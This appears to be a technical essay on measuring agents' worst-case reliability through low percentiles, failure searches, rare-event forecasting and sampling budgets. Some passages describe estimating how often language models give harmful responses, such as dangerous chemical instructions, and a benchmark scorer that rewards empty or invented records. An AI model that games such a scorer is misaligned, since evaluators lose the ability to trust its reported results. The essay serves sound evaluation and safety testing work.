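An evaluator can search for failures by changing levels to lower the agent's score, instead of waiting for failures to turn up. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this by optimising the structure of 3D mazes against agents that navigate from a first-person view and had reached human-level performance on average. They found that the agents could fail to reach the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes. The failures transferred to other agents, including some with very different network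 architectures. This suggests that the failures came more from something the agents shared, perhaps the kinds of maze they were trained on, than from a quirk of one network.

The simplicity of those mazes matters because a search for low scores can succeed trivially by building a level that nobody can solve. Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021), a method for generating training levels, avoids this by searching for high regret, the amount by which a second agent outscores the first on the same level. On an impossible maze both agents score 0, so the regret is 0. Regret is highest on easy mazes that the first agent fails, because the second agent can finish those quickly and earn a high score. The mazes in the experiment became longer during training but remained solvable. The same criterion would suit a search for test levels, because it distinguishes an impossible level from one where agent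 A scores 0 and agent B scores 0.5.

A single failing maze does not show which of its features caused the failure. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) searches for measurable features of a building that are associated with failure in a particular navigation agent. DD-PPO's success rate was 28.5 percentage points lower when the target was hard to see from inside the room that contained it. Uni-NaVid's success rate dropped most, by 37.3 points, on routes where the agent had to travel far before the target came into view. Since the two agents' main weaknesses differed, an evaluator cannot rely on the kind of transfer that Ruderman and colleagues found, and may have to repeat the search for each new agent.

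*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss real failures by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. Even a successful search doesn't estimate how common the failures are, so the evaluator should keep the levels it finds out of the percentile calculation. Adding ten newly found failures to H's test would make 18 zeros among 110 levels and lower H's 10th percentile from 0.9 to 0, although neither the agent nor the population of levels had changed.

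### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues' method both finds failures and estimates how often they occur. It trains a neural network to predict, from a level's starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from data already collected during the agent's training, when earlier versions failed much more often.

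To find a failure, the method draws a batch of levels from the ordinary distribution, runs the agent only on the one the network rates most dangerous, and repeats this until the agent fails. It uses only levels that random sampling would eventually have produced, unlike a search that designs new mazes.

| Typical (median) number of episodes to find one failure | Random sampling | With the failure predictor |
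|---|---|---|
| Simulated car hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid falling | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. A simpler alternative, rerunning the levels on which the agent failed during training, was often much faster than random sampling. But for one of the five humanoid agents it found no failures, even though that agent still failed on other levels. An agent can learn to handle the levels it once failed and still have the underlying weakness.

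The evaluator uses importance sampling to estimate the true failure rate from tests on dangerous levels. This means testing some levels more often than they naturally occur and giving each of their failures less weight. Suppose the network marks 1% of levels as suspicious, and the agent fails on a tenth of those and on no others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The evaluator would see one failure on average in 1,000 random episodes, but about 50 if half of the episodes used suspicious levels. Suspicious levels would then be 50 times as common as in the real distribution, so each failure would count as 1/50, and the estimate would be (50 × 1/50) / 1,000, or 0.1%.

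The method is unbiased even if the network is poor, as long as every level has some chance of selection. But a poor network makes the estimate unstable. In the example, a single failure on an unsuspicious level would count as 1.98 failures and roughly triple the estimate. Most tests of this size would include no such failure, and their estimates would be too low.

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the predictor greatly reduced the testing needed. Random sampling needed 11,000 episodes for the car and 510,000 for the humanoid to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The guided method needed 750 for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid. Among the 50 saved humanoid agents, the guided method selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

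This method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces an unrelated one, the network will select the wrong levels to test. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Forecasting failures from the levels already tested

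Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures without observing any. They study language models, where a query corresponds to a level and a failure is a harmful response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a query once may still answer it in one attempt out of a million. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

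If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−β),

where C and β are positive constants. Suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 at n = 10,000 and 1.78 at n = 100,000, which means probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries in which the model never misbehaved could thus predict a query that succeeds about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, on a scale that makes the relationship straight. The form of the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

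They tested the forecasts on models from Anthropic's Claude family, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of just the top ten, was less accurate. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. A model's behavior on typical queries apparently doesn't predict its extreme behavior well.

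These results apply to other tests only under certain assumptions. The later queries have to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that fails if users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. The test also has to be large enough for its ten highest values to belong to the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate beyond their evidence.

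The method also needs a graded measure in which near-failures lead up to failures. If an evaluator had tested H only on levels where it scores 0.9, those identical scores would not have predicted its zeros on other levels. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the tail of their risk scores is easier to forecast with Jones and colleagues' method.

Even an agent's success rate on its worst level may not show the total risk. If an agent succeeds on every level with probability 99.99%, then every percentile of its success rates, including the minimum, is 99.99%. But it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once over 10,000 episodes. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one harmful response could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

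Measuring such small probabilities for individual queries by plain repetition takes many samples, and several groups worked on reducing that number in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) generates responses with an unsafe model, which misbehaves often, and reweights them to match the model under test. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful response in 500 samples.

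*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, each reaching a higher score than the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a probability of one in a billion. This method again needs a graded score. Uesato and colleagues ruled out similar techniques for their humanoid because a record of whether it fell contains no intermediate steps.

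An evaluator who only wants to find failures that a first round of testing missed may not need an exact probability. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the first results and what the prompts have in common to decide which prompts to rerun.

A probability of failure, like a percentile, depends on the distribution of tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore specifies a reference distribution of prompts before estimating how often a model's use of resources exceeds a severe threshold. It gives estimates for ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

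## How many levels and runs a low percentile needs

An observed 10th percentile can be wrong because the evaluator tests only a sample of the levels that a generator can produce and runs the agent only a few times on each. Testing more levels reduces only the error from sampling levels, while running the agent more often on the same levels reduces only the error from having few runs on each.

### Error from the choice of levels

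Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the agent's true score on every level in the sample. Let q be the 10th percentile of the agent's true scores over all levels the generator can produce, and let B be the number of sampled levels on which the agent scores below q. Each of the n sampled levels has a 10% chance of being one of these, so B follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.1n and standard deviation √(0.09n).

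After sorting, the i-th lowest score is below q if B is at least i, and the j-th lowest is at or above q if B is less than j. The interval between those two scores therefore contains q whenever i ≤ B < j, and the evaluator picks i and j so that this happens 95% of the time. Bland (2015), in *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives a formula for the two positions:

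np ± 1.96 √(np(1 − p)),

where p is 0.1 for the 10th percentile. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. If many scores tie, the interval is still valid and may be wider than necessary.

| Levels tested | Position of the 10th percentile | 95% interval, in positions | The same interval, in observed percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10th lowest | 4th to 16th | 4 to 16 |
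| 1,000 | 100th lowest | 81st to 119th | 8.1 to 11.9 |
| 11,746 (as in XLand) | 1,175th lowest | 1,111th to 1,239th | 9.5 to 10.5 |

Bland rounds both positions up, which for 100 levels would give the 5th and 16th lowest scores. An exact binomial calculation shows that the interval between them contains the true 10th percentile only 93.6% of the time, while the interval from the 4th to the 16th contains it 95.2% of the time. With fewer than 29 levels, even the lowest score in the sample has more than a 5% chance of lying above the true 10th percentile.

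The interval's width in points of score depends on how steep the percentile curve is around that percentile. If the 100 levels used to compare agents A and B are a random sample, A's interval runs from its 4th lowest score, 0, to its 16th lowest, 0.9, which is its whole range of scores. B's interval runs from 0.5 to 0.75. The earlier conclusion that B has the better 10th percentile is correct for those 100 levels but uncertain for the generator. With 1,000 levels in the same proportions, A's interval shrinks to the single value 0 and B's to 0.5.

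The calculation also assumes that the levels are independent. XLand's 11,746 test levels contain only 1,678 combinations of world and game, each paired with seven co-players. If the co-player made no difference, the effective sample size would be 1,678, and the interval would run from about the 8.6th to the 11.4th observed percentile.

A sample can also miss a kind of failure. By the earlier formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, the evaluator needs about 300 levels for a 95% chance of including a kind that occurs on 1% of levels. Surgeons use the same calculation in reverse. After n operations without a particular complication, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

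### Bounds for the whole curve

These intervals are for one percentile, chosen in advance. If an evaluator calculates them for ten percentiles and then reports the most striking, the chance of error is higher than 5%. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by bounding the whole percentile curve at once. The paper uses losses, where high values are bad, but the method carries over to scores. For each observed score, the method sets an upper limit on the share of the population below that score, chosen so that all the limits hold together with 95% probability. The evaluator can then calculate a percentile, the mean or the lower-tail mean from the resulting pessimistic curve, and each result is a valid lower bound on the true value, even if the evaluator decides afterwards which to report.

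This generality makes the bounds looser. The simplest band of this kind, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, has the same width at every percentile. With 1,000 levels, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so the true 10th percentile lies between the observed percentiles 5.7 and 14.3. With 100 levels, the margin is 13.6 points, which is more than 10, so the band gives no useful lower limit for the 10th percentile. Snell and colleagues therefore use a statistic that can focus on one part of the curve, such as the tail. They also show how to compare several candidates. If the evaluator is choosing among ten agents and accepts a 5% chance of error overall, each agent's bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence.

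Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, find these bounds too cautious because they held in all 1,000 repetitions of tests on image and text classifiers, with 200 scores for setting the bound and 500 for checking it. Their own bounds use the fact that n observed scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and if m new scores come from the same distribution, every way of distributing them among the gaps is equally likely. These bounds held in 90% to 96% of repetitions and brought the actual risk up to 79% closer to the permitted level. A method whose guarantee applies only to large samples held in about 84%, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure. Their main proof assumes that no two scores are equal, which is rarely true of agents with many zeros, but they also prove a version that allows ties.

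### How noise lowers a low percentile

In practice the evaluator does not know the agent's true score on a level, only the agent's average score over a few episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every level, so every percentile of its true success rates is 0.8, and the evaluator tests it on a very large number of levels.

| Runs per level | Mean | Observed 10th percentile | Observed 90th percentile |
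|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With five runs, the agent succeeds at most twice on 5.8% of levels and at most three times on 26.3%, so the level at the 10th percentile has three successes out of five. Good and bad luck cancel in the mean, but sorting the levels by score puts the unlucky ones at the bottom. Adding levels does not help, because the result on each new level is just as noisy.

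Noise can raise a low percentile as well as lower it. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on 12% of levels and always on the rest. Its true 10th percentile is 0.2, but with five runs per level the observed one is 0.4, because lucky results move some of the hard levels up the ranking. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, analyse the same problem for banks and expect noise to make the tail look worse than it is for the kinds of distribution that occur in practice. The upward error matters most when the levels an agent fails on form a separate group only slightly larger than the percentile's cut-off.

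Language-model agents are noisy enough for this to matter. When Wiedmann and colleagues analysed their scientific tasks, differences between configurations of the agent explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, and the other 53.9% came from differences between runs of the same configuration. Configurations with lower scores also varied more from run to run. If the same is true of levels, the scores that determine a low percentile are the noisiest.

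*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that a success rate based on one run per task can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which should remove most of the randomness in its choice of words, still left a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs per task, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Those figures are for an average, where noise cancels more than it does in a low percentile.

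### Correcting for noise

The most direct remedy is to run each level more often, but this is slow. In the table above, halving the error in the 10th percentile takes about four times as many runs.

Shrinkage is cheaper. It moves each level's observed score towards the overall mean, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between levels is likely to be noise:

adjusted score = overall mean + w · (observed score − overall mean), with w = V / (V + S/m),

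where V is the variance of the true scores between levels, S is the variance between runs on the same level, and m is the number of runs. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time everywhere, V is 0, so w is 0 and every level gets an adjusted score of 0.8, which is correct.

But when the levels differ, shrinkage overcorrects a low percentile. The adjusted scores have a variance of wV, so if w is 0.5, their standard deviation is 71% of the true one and their 10th percentile will usually be too high. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate the score on one particular level, but to estimate a percentile, the evaluator needs the distribution of true scores across all levels.

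Evaluators can learn a lot about that distribution without knowing the score on any single level. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the example of tossing each of many coins twice and finding that about a quarter show heads both times. If the other three outcomes are equally common, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, even though a coin that landed heads twice looks biased when considered alone. The same reasoning can be used to distinguish agents F and G from the earlier example, which both have a 70% success rate. F always passes the same levels, so it passes 70% of all levels twice in a row, while G passes only 49% twice. The share passed twice, minus the square of the success rate, estimates V, which is 0.21 for F and 0 for G.

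*Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) summarises theoretical results on the accuracy of this approach. If the number of runs t is small compared with the number of levels, the most likely distribution of true success rates, given the results, has an error of order 1/t. Using the observed rates directly gives an error of order 1/√t, plus a term for the number of levels. The error is the average distance between the estimated and true percentile curves, so it can be small even when the estimated 10th percentile is inaccurate.

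Each of these corrections requires at least two runs per level. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends running a pilot test with two or three runs and publishing the variance between problems alongside the score. It also warns against pooling runs when calculating confidence intervals. Treating five runs on each of 200 levels as 1,000 separate levels can make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. It is safer to resample whole levels, keeping all the runs on a level together.

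### Dividing a budget between levels and runs

Gordy and Juneja's problem has the same two layers. To find a percentile of a portfolio's losses, a bank simulates many future states of the market, and in each of them runs further simulations to estimate what the portfolio would be worth. A market state corresponds to a level and a further simulation to an episode. With n levels and m runs on each, the mean squared error of the estimated percentile is approximately

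a/n + b/m².

The first term is the random error from sampling levels. The second is the squared bias from noise, and the bias itself shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the true scores are smoothly spread. The constants a and b depend on the shape of the curve near the percentile. For a fixed total number of episodes, the error is lowest when m grows as the cube root of the total and n grows as the two-thirds power of the total. With eight times the budget, the evaluator should therefore double the runs per level and test four times as many levels. A large fixed setup overhead for each level reduces the number of levels the evaluator can test, but does not change the best number of runs per level.

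Suppose an agent's true scores across levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score on a single level also varies by 0.2 from run to run, and the evaluator can run 10,000 episodes.

| Levels × runs | Bias of the 10th percentile | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | −0.106 | 0.005 | 0.106 |
| 2,000 × 5 | −0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 × 10 | −0.013 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
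| 500 × 20 | −0.006 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 100 × 100 | −0.001 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The best division is about 700 levels with 14 runs each, but 10 to 20 runs per level is nearly as good. The worst is one run on each of 10,000 levels, although that would be the best way to estimate the mean. It also looks the most precise, because a confidence interval based on levels alone includes the random error of 0.005 but not the bias of −0.106.

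Gordy and Juneja suggest two refinements. The first is a jackknife, which estimates the bias by comparing results from all the runs with results from fewer runs. The simplest version doubles the estimate from all m runs and subtracts the estimate from half of them. In the example, with 10 runs and 5, this reduces the bias from −0.013 to about −0.001, though it increases the random error. The second refinement is to choose the number of runs for each level based on its first results. For a 10th percentile, extra runs are most useful on levels where the agent scores close to the cut-off. They are less useful on a level where it averages 0.95 after five runs, because that level will probably not end up in the bottom tenth.

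*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that if the true value changes smoothly from one scenario to the next, nearly the whole budget can go to new scenarios, with very few runs on each, because neighbouring scenarios provide information about each other. This may work for a robot on slopes of varying steepness, but it is less promising for XLand, where negating one statement in a goal can turn an easy game into an impossible one.

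### Rerunning the worst levels

As with agent G earlier, the bottom tenth of a list of levels can consist entirely of levels where the agent was unlucky, and this bad luck also distorts the lower-tail mean. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every level, with five runs per level, the tenth of levels with the lowest results have an average measured success rate of 0.47 instead of 0.8. Rerunning those levels after further training would show an improvement even if the agent had learned nothing.

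Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, designed an evaluation protocol that guards against this. They compare methods for choosing training levels and measure how each trained agent performs on its own worst levels. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent for 10 episodes on each, and select the α% with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent again on the selected levels and report the average success rate from the new episodes.

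The new episodes remove bad luck from the reported scores, but some levels were still selected because of it. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on the hardest 10% of levels and 80% of the time on the rest, so its true lower-tail mean at 10% is 0.5. After 10 episodes per level, only about 64% of the levels in the observed bottom tenth are from the hardest 10%, and the rest are easier levels with unlucky results.

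| | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|
| First 10 episodes | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.50 |
| Fresh episodes on the selected levels | 0.61 |

On average, the first figure is too low and the second too high, so the true value usually lies between them. The protocol already produces both, so an evaluator can report them without running more episodes. If they are far apart, the first round had too few episodes to identify the worst levels.

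### Variation between training runs

Comparing training methods, rather than fixed agents, adds a third source of error, because rerunning the same method with a different random seed produces a different agent. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat one complete run of the training procedure as a single observation of the method, so ten thousand test episodes with one trained agent still count as one observation. They add that researchers usually tune a method's settings first and then measure only the variation between seeds at the best settings, which leaves out the luck involved in tuning.

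*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measured how much seeds matter by training each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published comparisons on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs. The paper found that the median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs for its uncertainty to become small, and that one published ranking of two methods was probably reversed. The median was also biased. For the method SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by about a third of SPR's apparent advantage over a competitor. The bias arises in the same way as with noisy levels, because sorting games by their average scores over a few runs distorts the curve.

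The paper recommends a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the training runs within each game and recalculates the summary. This treats the 26 games as fixed, which is reasonable for Atari. If the levels come from a generator, the evaluator has to resample them too, or the confidence interval will leave out the error from sampling levels.

Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments to learn the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated small experiments by sampling from those results. With every environment weighted equally, nominal 95% intervals were 95% reliable only with more than about 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair. Many highly cited papers use one to five. These results concern averages, and the researchers note that someone who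 cares about reliability on every problem should choose a measure that includes the lower tail. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation to serve as the only evidence for a method.

Large agents make the problem worse because each training run takes so much compute. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses a single seed for each version when comparing AdA's components, on the grounds that AdA's results varied little between seeds. Rutherford and colleagues trained 5 or 10 agents with each method, calculated each agent's lower-tail mean, and reported the average across agents and its standard error.

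Their order of calculation is also the right one for percentiles. Suppose a method produces five agents, which are tested on the same 100 levels. Each agent scores 0 on 15 levels and 0.9 on the rest, and no two agents fail the same level. Every agent then has a 10th percentile of 0. If the evaluator first averages each level's score over the five agents, 75 levels score 0.72 and 25 score 0.9, so the 10th percentile is 0.72, which overstates the reliability of every agent.

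### A test plan for agents A and B

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two agents, A and B, has the higher 10th percentile score across all the levels a generator can produce. The evaluator does not know that 15% of levels are hard, or that A scores 0 on those and 0.9 on the rest, while B scores 0.5 on the hard levels and 0.75 on the rest. Before testing, the evaluator fixes the generator, the reference returns, the percentile and the decision rule. The rule is to pick a winner only if the agents' 95% intervals do not overlap.

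The first step is a pilot with 50 levels and three runs on each, to estimate roughly how many levels A fails and how much scores vary between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 on levels where an agent earns any reward, and A scores zero on every run of the levels it fails. With one run per level, B's observed 10th percentile would be about 0.31. With five runs, it would be very close to the true value of 0.5, so five are enough here.

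The number of levels needed depends on A, because A's interval separates from B's only if its upper end is still zero. This requires the sample to contain enough hard levels.

| Levels | Upper end of the interval | Chance that A's score there is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16th lowest | 43% |
| 200 | 29th lowest | 62% |
| 400 | 52nd lowest | 88% |
| 600 | 75th lowest | 96% |
| 1,000 | 119th lowest | over 99% |

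With 100 levels, the test would probably be inconclusive. An evaluator who ignored the intervals and just compared the two 10th percentiles would choose A in about 5.5% of samples, the ones with fewer than ten hard levels.

The evaluator chooses 600 new levels and runs both agents five times on each, a total of 6,000 episodes. Both agents play the same levels so that neither gets an easier sample. The evaluator then averages the five runs on each level, sorts each agent's 600 averages, and takes the 60th lowest as the 10th percentile and the 46th and 75th lowest as the ends of the interval. For A, all three will most likely be 0. For B, they will be around 0.5, so B has the higher 10th percentile. Finally, the evaluator runs each agent again on its 60 lowest levels to get a second estimate of the lower-tail mean and see which failures recur.

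To compare the training methods that produced A and B, the evaluator has to repeat all of this with several newly trained agents from each method. The 600 levels can stay the same, provided nobody has used them to adjust the training.

The plan works with 600 levels because A's failure rate of 15% is well above the 10% cut-off. If A failed on only 11% of levels, its true 10th percentile would still be 0 and B's would still be 0.5, but the evaluator would need nearly 10,000 levels for a 90% chance of a clear result.

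## The case for putting low percentiles before the mean, and the case against

An evaluator who follows this plan will usually choose B, which has the higher 10th percentile, while one who goes by the mean will choose A, whose mean is 0.765 against B's 0.7125. A report can print both figures, but someone who needs one agent has to decide which figure comes first. There are four main arguments for putting the low percentile first, though some of them better support a different measure.

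### Averages hide rare failures

Stooke and colleagues' main objection to the average is that it dilutes rare failures. This objection holds only if the failures are concentrated in kinds of level that make up little of the test, and if failing on those kinds matters more than their share suggests. If it doesn't matter more, a small drop in the mean accurately measures a small problem.

Language-model agents can have this kind of profile. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested eight models on ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download records from a simulated trade-data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. A random seed determines the records and the faults. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean but scored 0 on its worst seed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. The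 ranking by mean does not show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to step in when the agent fails.

But a percentile can hide the same failures more thoroughly than the mean does. Agent H scores 0 on 8 levels and 0.9 on the other 92, while another agent scores 0.828 on all 100. Their means are equal, but H has the higher 10th percentile, 0.9 against 0.828, even though only H fails any level completely.

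A lower cut-off would have revealed H's failures, since its 5th percentile is 0. But choosing a cut-off below the failing share requires knowing that share, and the argument for low percentiles began with failures that nobody had noticed. The lower-tail mean depends less on the choice of cut-off. Over the worst tenth of levels, H averages 0.18 and the other agent 0.828. The argument for low percentiles is therefore a good one against relying on the mean alone, but it supports the 10th percentile in particular only when the agent fails on at least a tenth of the levels.

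### Nobody knows how people will use the agent

A mean over test levels predicts the average score in use only if each kind of level is as common in use as in the test. XLand has no real users whose tasks could be compared with the test levels, and a company that releases an agent for office work can only guess what people will ask it to do.

A's lead over B depends on that guess. It disappears once hard levels make up more than about 23% of use, which is only 1.54 times their 15% share of the test. If half of all use consisted of hard levels, A would average 0.45 and B 0.625.

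If no level is more than 1/α times as common in use as it was in the test, the expected score in use is at least the mean of the worst α share of the test scores, however else the mix of levels changes.

In the proof, each of the n test levels has a weight of 1/n in the test and at most 1/(αn) in use. If αn is a whole number, the expected score is lowest when the αn worst levels each get this maximum weight, because their weights then add up to 1 and any other permitted pattern of use moves weight to levels with the same or higher scores. The lowest expected score is therefore the plain average over those αn levels.

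*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) states this result for an agent's returns. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses it to test prediction models, and describes it as the worst average over any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. The two versions agree because a group with a share α can become at most 1/α times as common, when it accounts for all use.

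| Largest factor by which any level can become more common | Lowest possible average, Agent A | Lowest possible average, Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.765 | 0.7125 |
| 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues also do the reverse calculation. They start from the lowest average the user will accept and work out how much more common any level could become before the average might fall below it. If the user needs an average of 0.6, A will meet it as long as no level becomes more than 2.2 times as common. For B, the limit is 4 times.

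These arguments don't apply to someone who knows the distribution of use. If a company's records show that 15% of jobs are hard, that share is stable, and a point of score is worth the same on every job, then choosing B loses 0.0525 points per job to guard against a change that won't happen. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), which tests language-model agents on long tasks, describes the average over repeated runs as the expected accuracy in production with one attempt per question. That is the right figure to maximise if the questions in production resemble those in the benchmark. If they differ in a known way, the evaluator can reweight the levels and still use a mean.

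The reply is that few developers have such records before release, and users' habits change afterwards. This is often true, but it doesn't justify preparing for every imaginable change. Someone confident that no kind of level will become even 1.5 times as common should still choose A.

The guarantee also applies to the lower-tail mean, not the percentile. H has a 10th percentile of 0.9, but it would average 0.18 if its eight failing levels became ten times as common. The 10th percentile alone gives a weaker guarantee. At most nine levels in 100 score below it, so if no level can become more than twice as common, those nine make up at most 18% of use. If no score is negative, a 10th percentile of 0.9 then guarantees an average of at least 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.74. If levels can become up to ten times as common, it guarantees only 0.09.

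Neither guarantee covers kinds of level left out of the test. Both can also be too pessimistic if the evaluator applies them to single runs. Agent G succeeds 70% of the time on every level, so it will average 70% however the mix of levels changes. But after one run per level, the worst tenth of its results has a mean of 0. Li and colleagues avoid this by first estimating the average result for each combination of chosen attributes, such as a patient's age and race, and then finding the worst share. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest an α of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. An evaluator of agents could group levels by goal or layout in the same way.

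Single runs are the right unit if bad luck might become more common, for example because the online services an agent relies on become less dependable. Rigter and colleagues show that this kind of change multiplies with changes in how common each level is. A permitted factor of 10 therefore covers a level that becomes five times as common while an unlucky course of events on that level becomes twice as likely.

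### A low percentile guarantees a minimum on most levels

If an agent's 20th percentile score is 0.5, it scores at least 0.5 on 80% of levels, which is one reason *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* prefers the percentile to an average. A mean gives much less information about how many levels the agent handles well. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.5 guarantees only that the agent scores at least 0.25 on a third of the levels, since it might score 1 on that third and just under 0.25 on the rest.

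The argument depends on a score of 0.5 representing a useful result, and roughly the same quality of result on every level. A poor scoring method can make that false. ComtradeBench's original scorer checked the form of a submission but never compared its records with the correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty data file with tidy accompanying information, it scored 0.648. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. Under that scorer, an agent could have had a 20th percentile well above 0.5 without submitting any records. The scores in the comparison of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku come from a replacement that checks the records.

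Even with a good scorer, the guarantee doesn't cover how well the agent does on the other levels. Agents D and E both have a 20th percentile of 0.3, although E scores 1 on half of the levels and D on none. More generally, Manski (1986) proved in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that a person who chooses by a percentile will never strictly prefer a dominated option to the one that dominates it, but may be indifferent between them.

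Manski's remedy is to apply a second measure, and if necessary a third, when the first ends in a tie. An evaluator could compare 20th percentiles first and means second. But exact ties are rare among real agents, and a lead of 0.001 at the 20th percentile would outweigh any difference in the mean. The remedy is useful only if the evaluator treats differences within the margin of error as ties.

A user with a definite pass mark may not need a percentile, because the share of levels on which an agent exceeds that mark directly measures what they want to know. Manski also studies a rule that maximises the probability of exceeding a fixed value, which for agents is this share. With a pass mark of 0.4, B passes on every level and A on 85%. With a pass mark of 0.8, A still passes on 85% and B on none. A percentile is more useful in a published report, whose readers may have different pass marks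 or none.

### Gains on a few levels can dominate a mean

The AdA paper's other reason for using a percentile is that an average rewards better scores on a few outlying levels. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, scoring 50 times the human level on one game adds about 88 percentage points to the mean, while raising another game from random play to human level adds less than two. DreamerV2 scores more than 50 times the human level on James Bond.

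Percentiles solve this problem, but so do simpler changes to the mean. Suppose an agent scores 0 on ten levels and 1 on 90, and its developers can raise either one score from 1 to 11 or all ten zeros to 1. In this example, a capped mean counts any score above 1 as 1, and a trimmed mean drops the ten lowest and ten highest scores before averaging.

| | Mean | Capped mean | Trimmed mean | 10th percentile |
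|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| One score raised to 11 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten zeros raised to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

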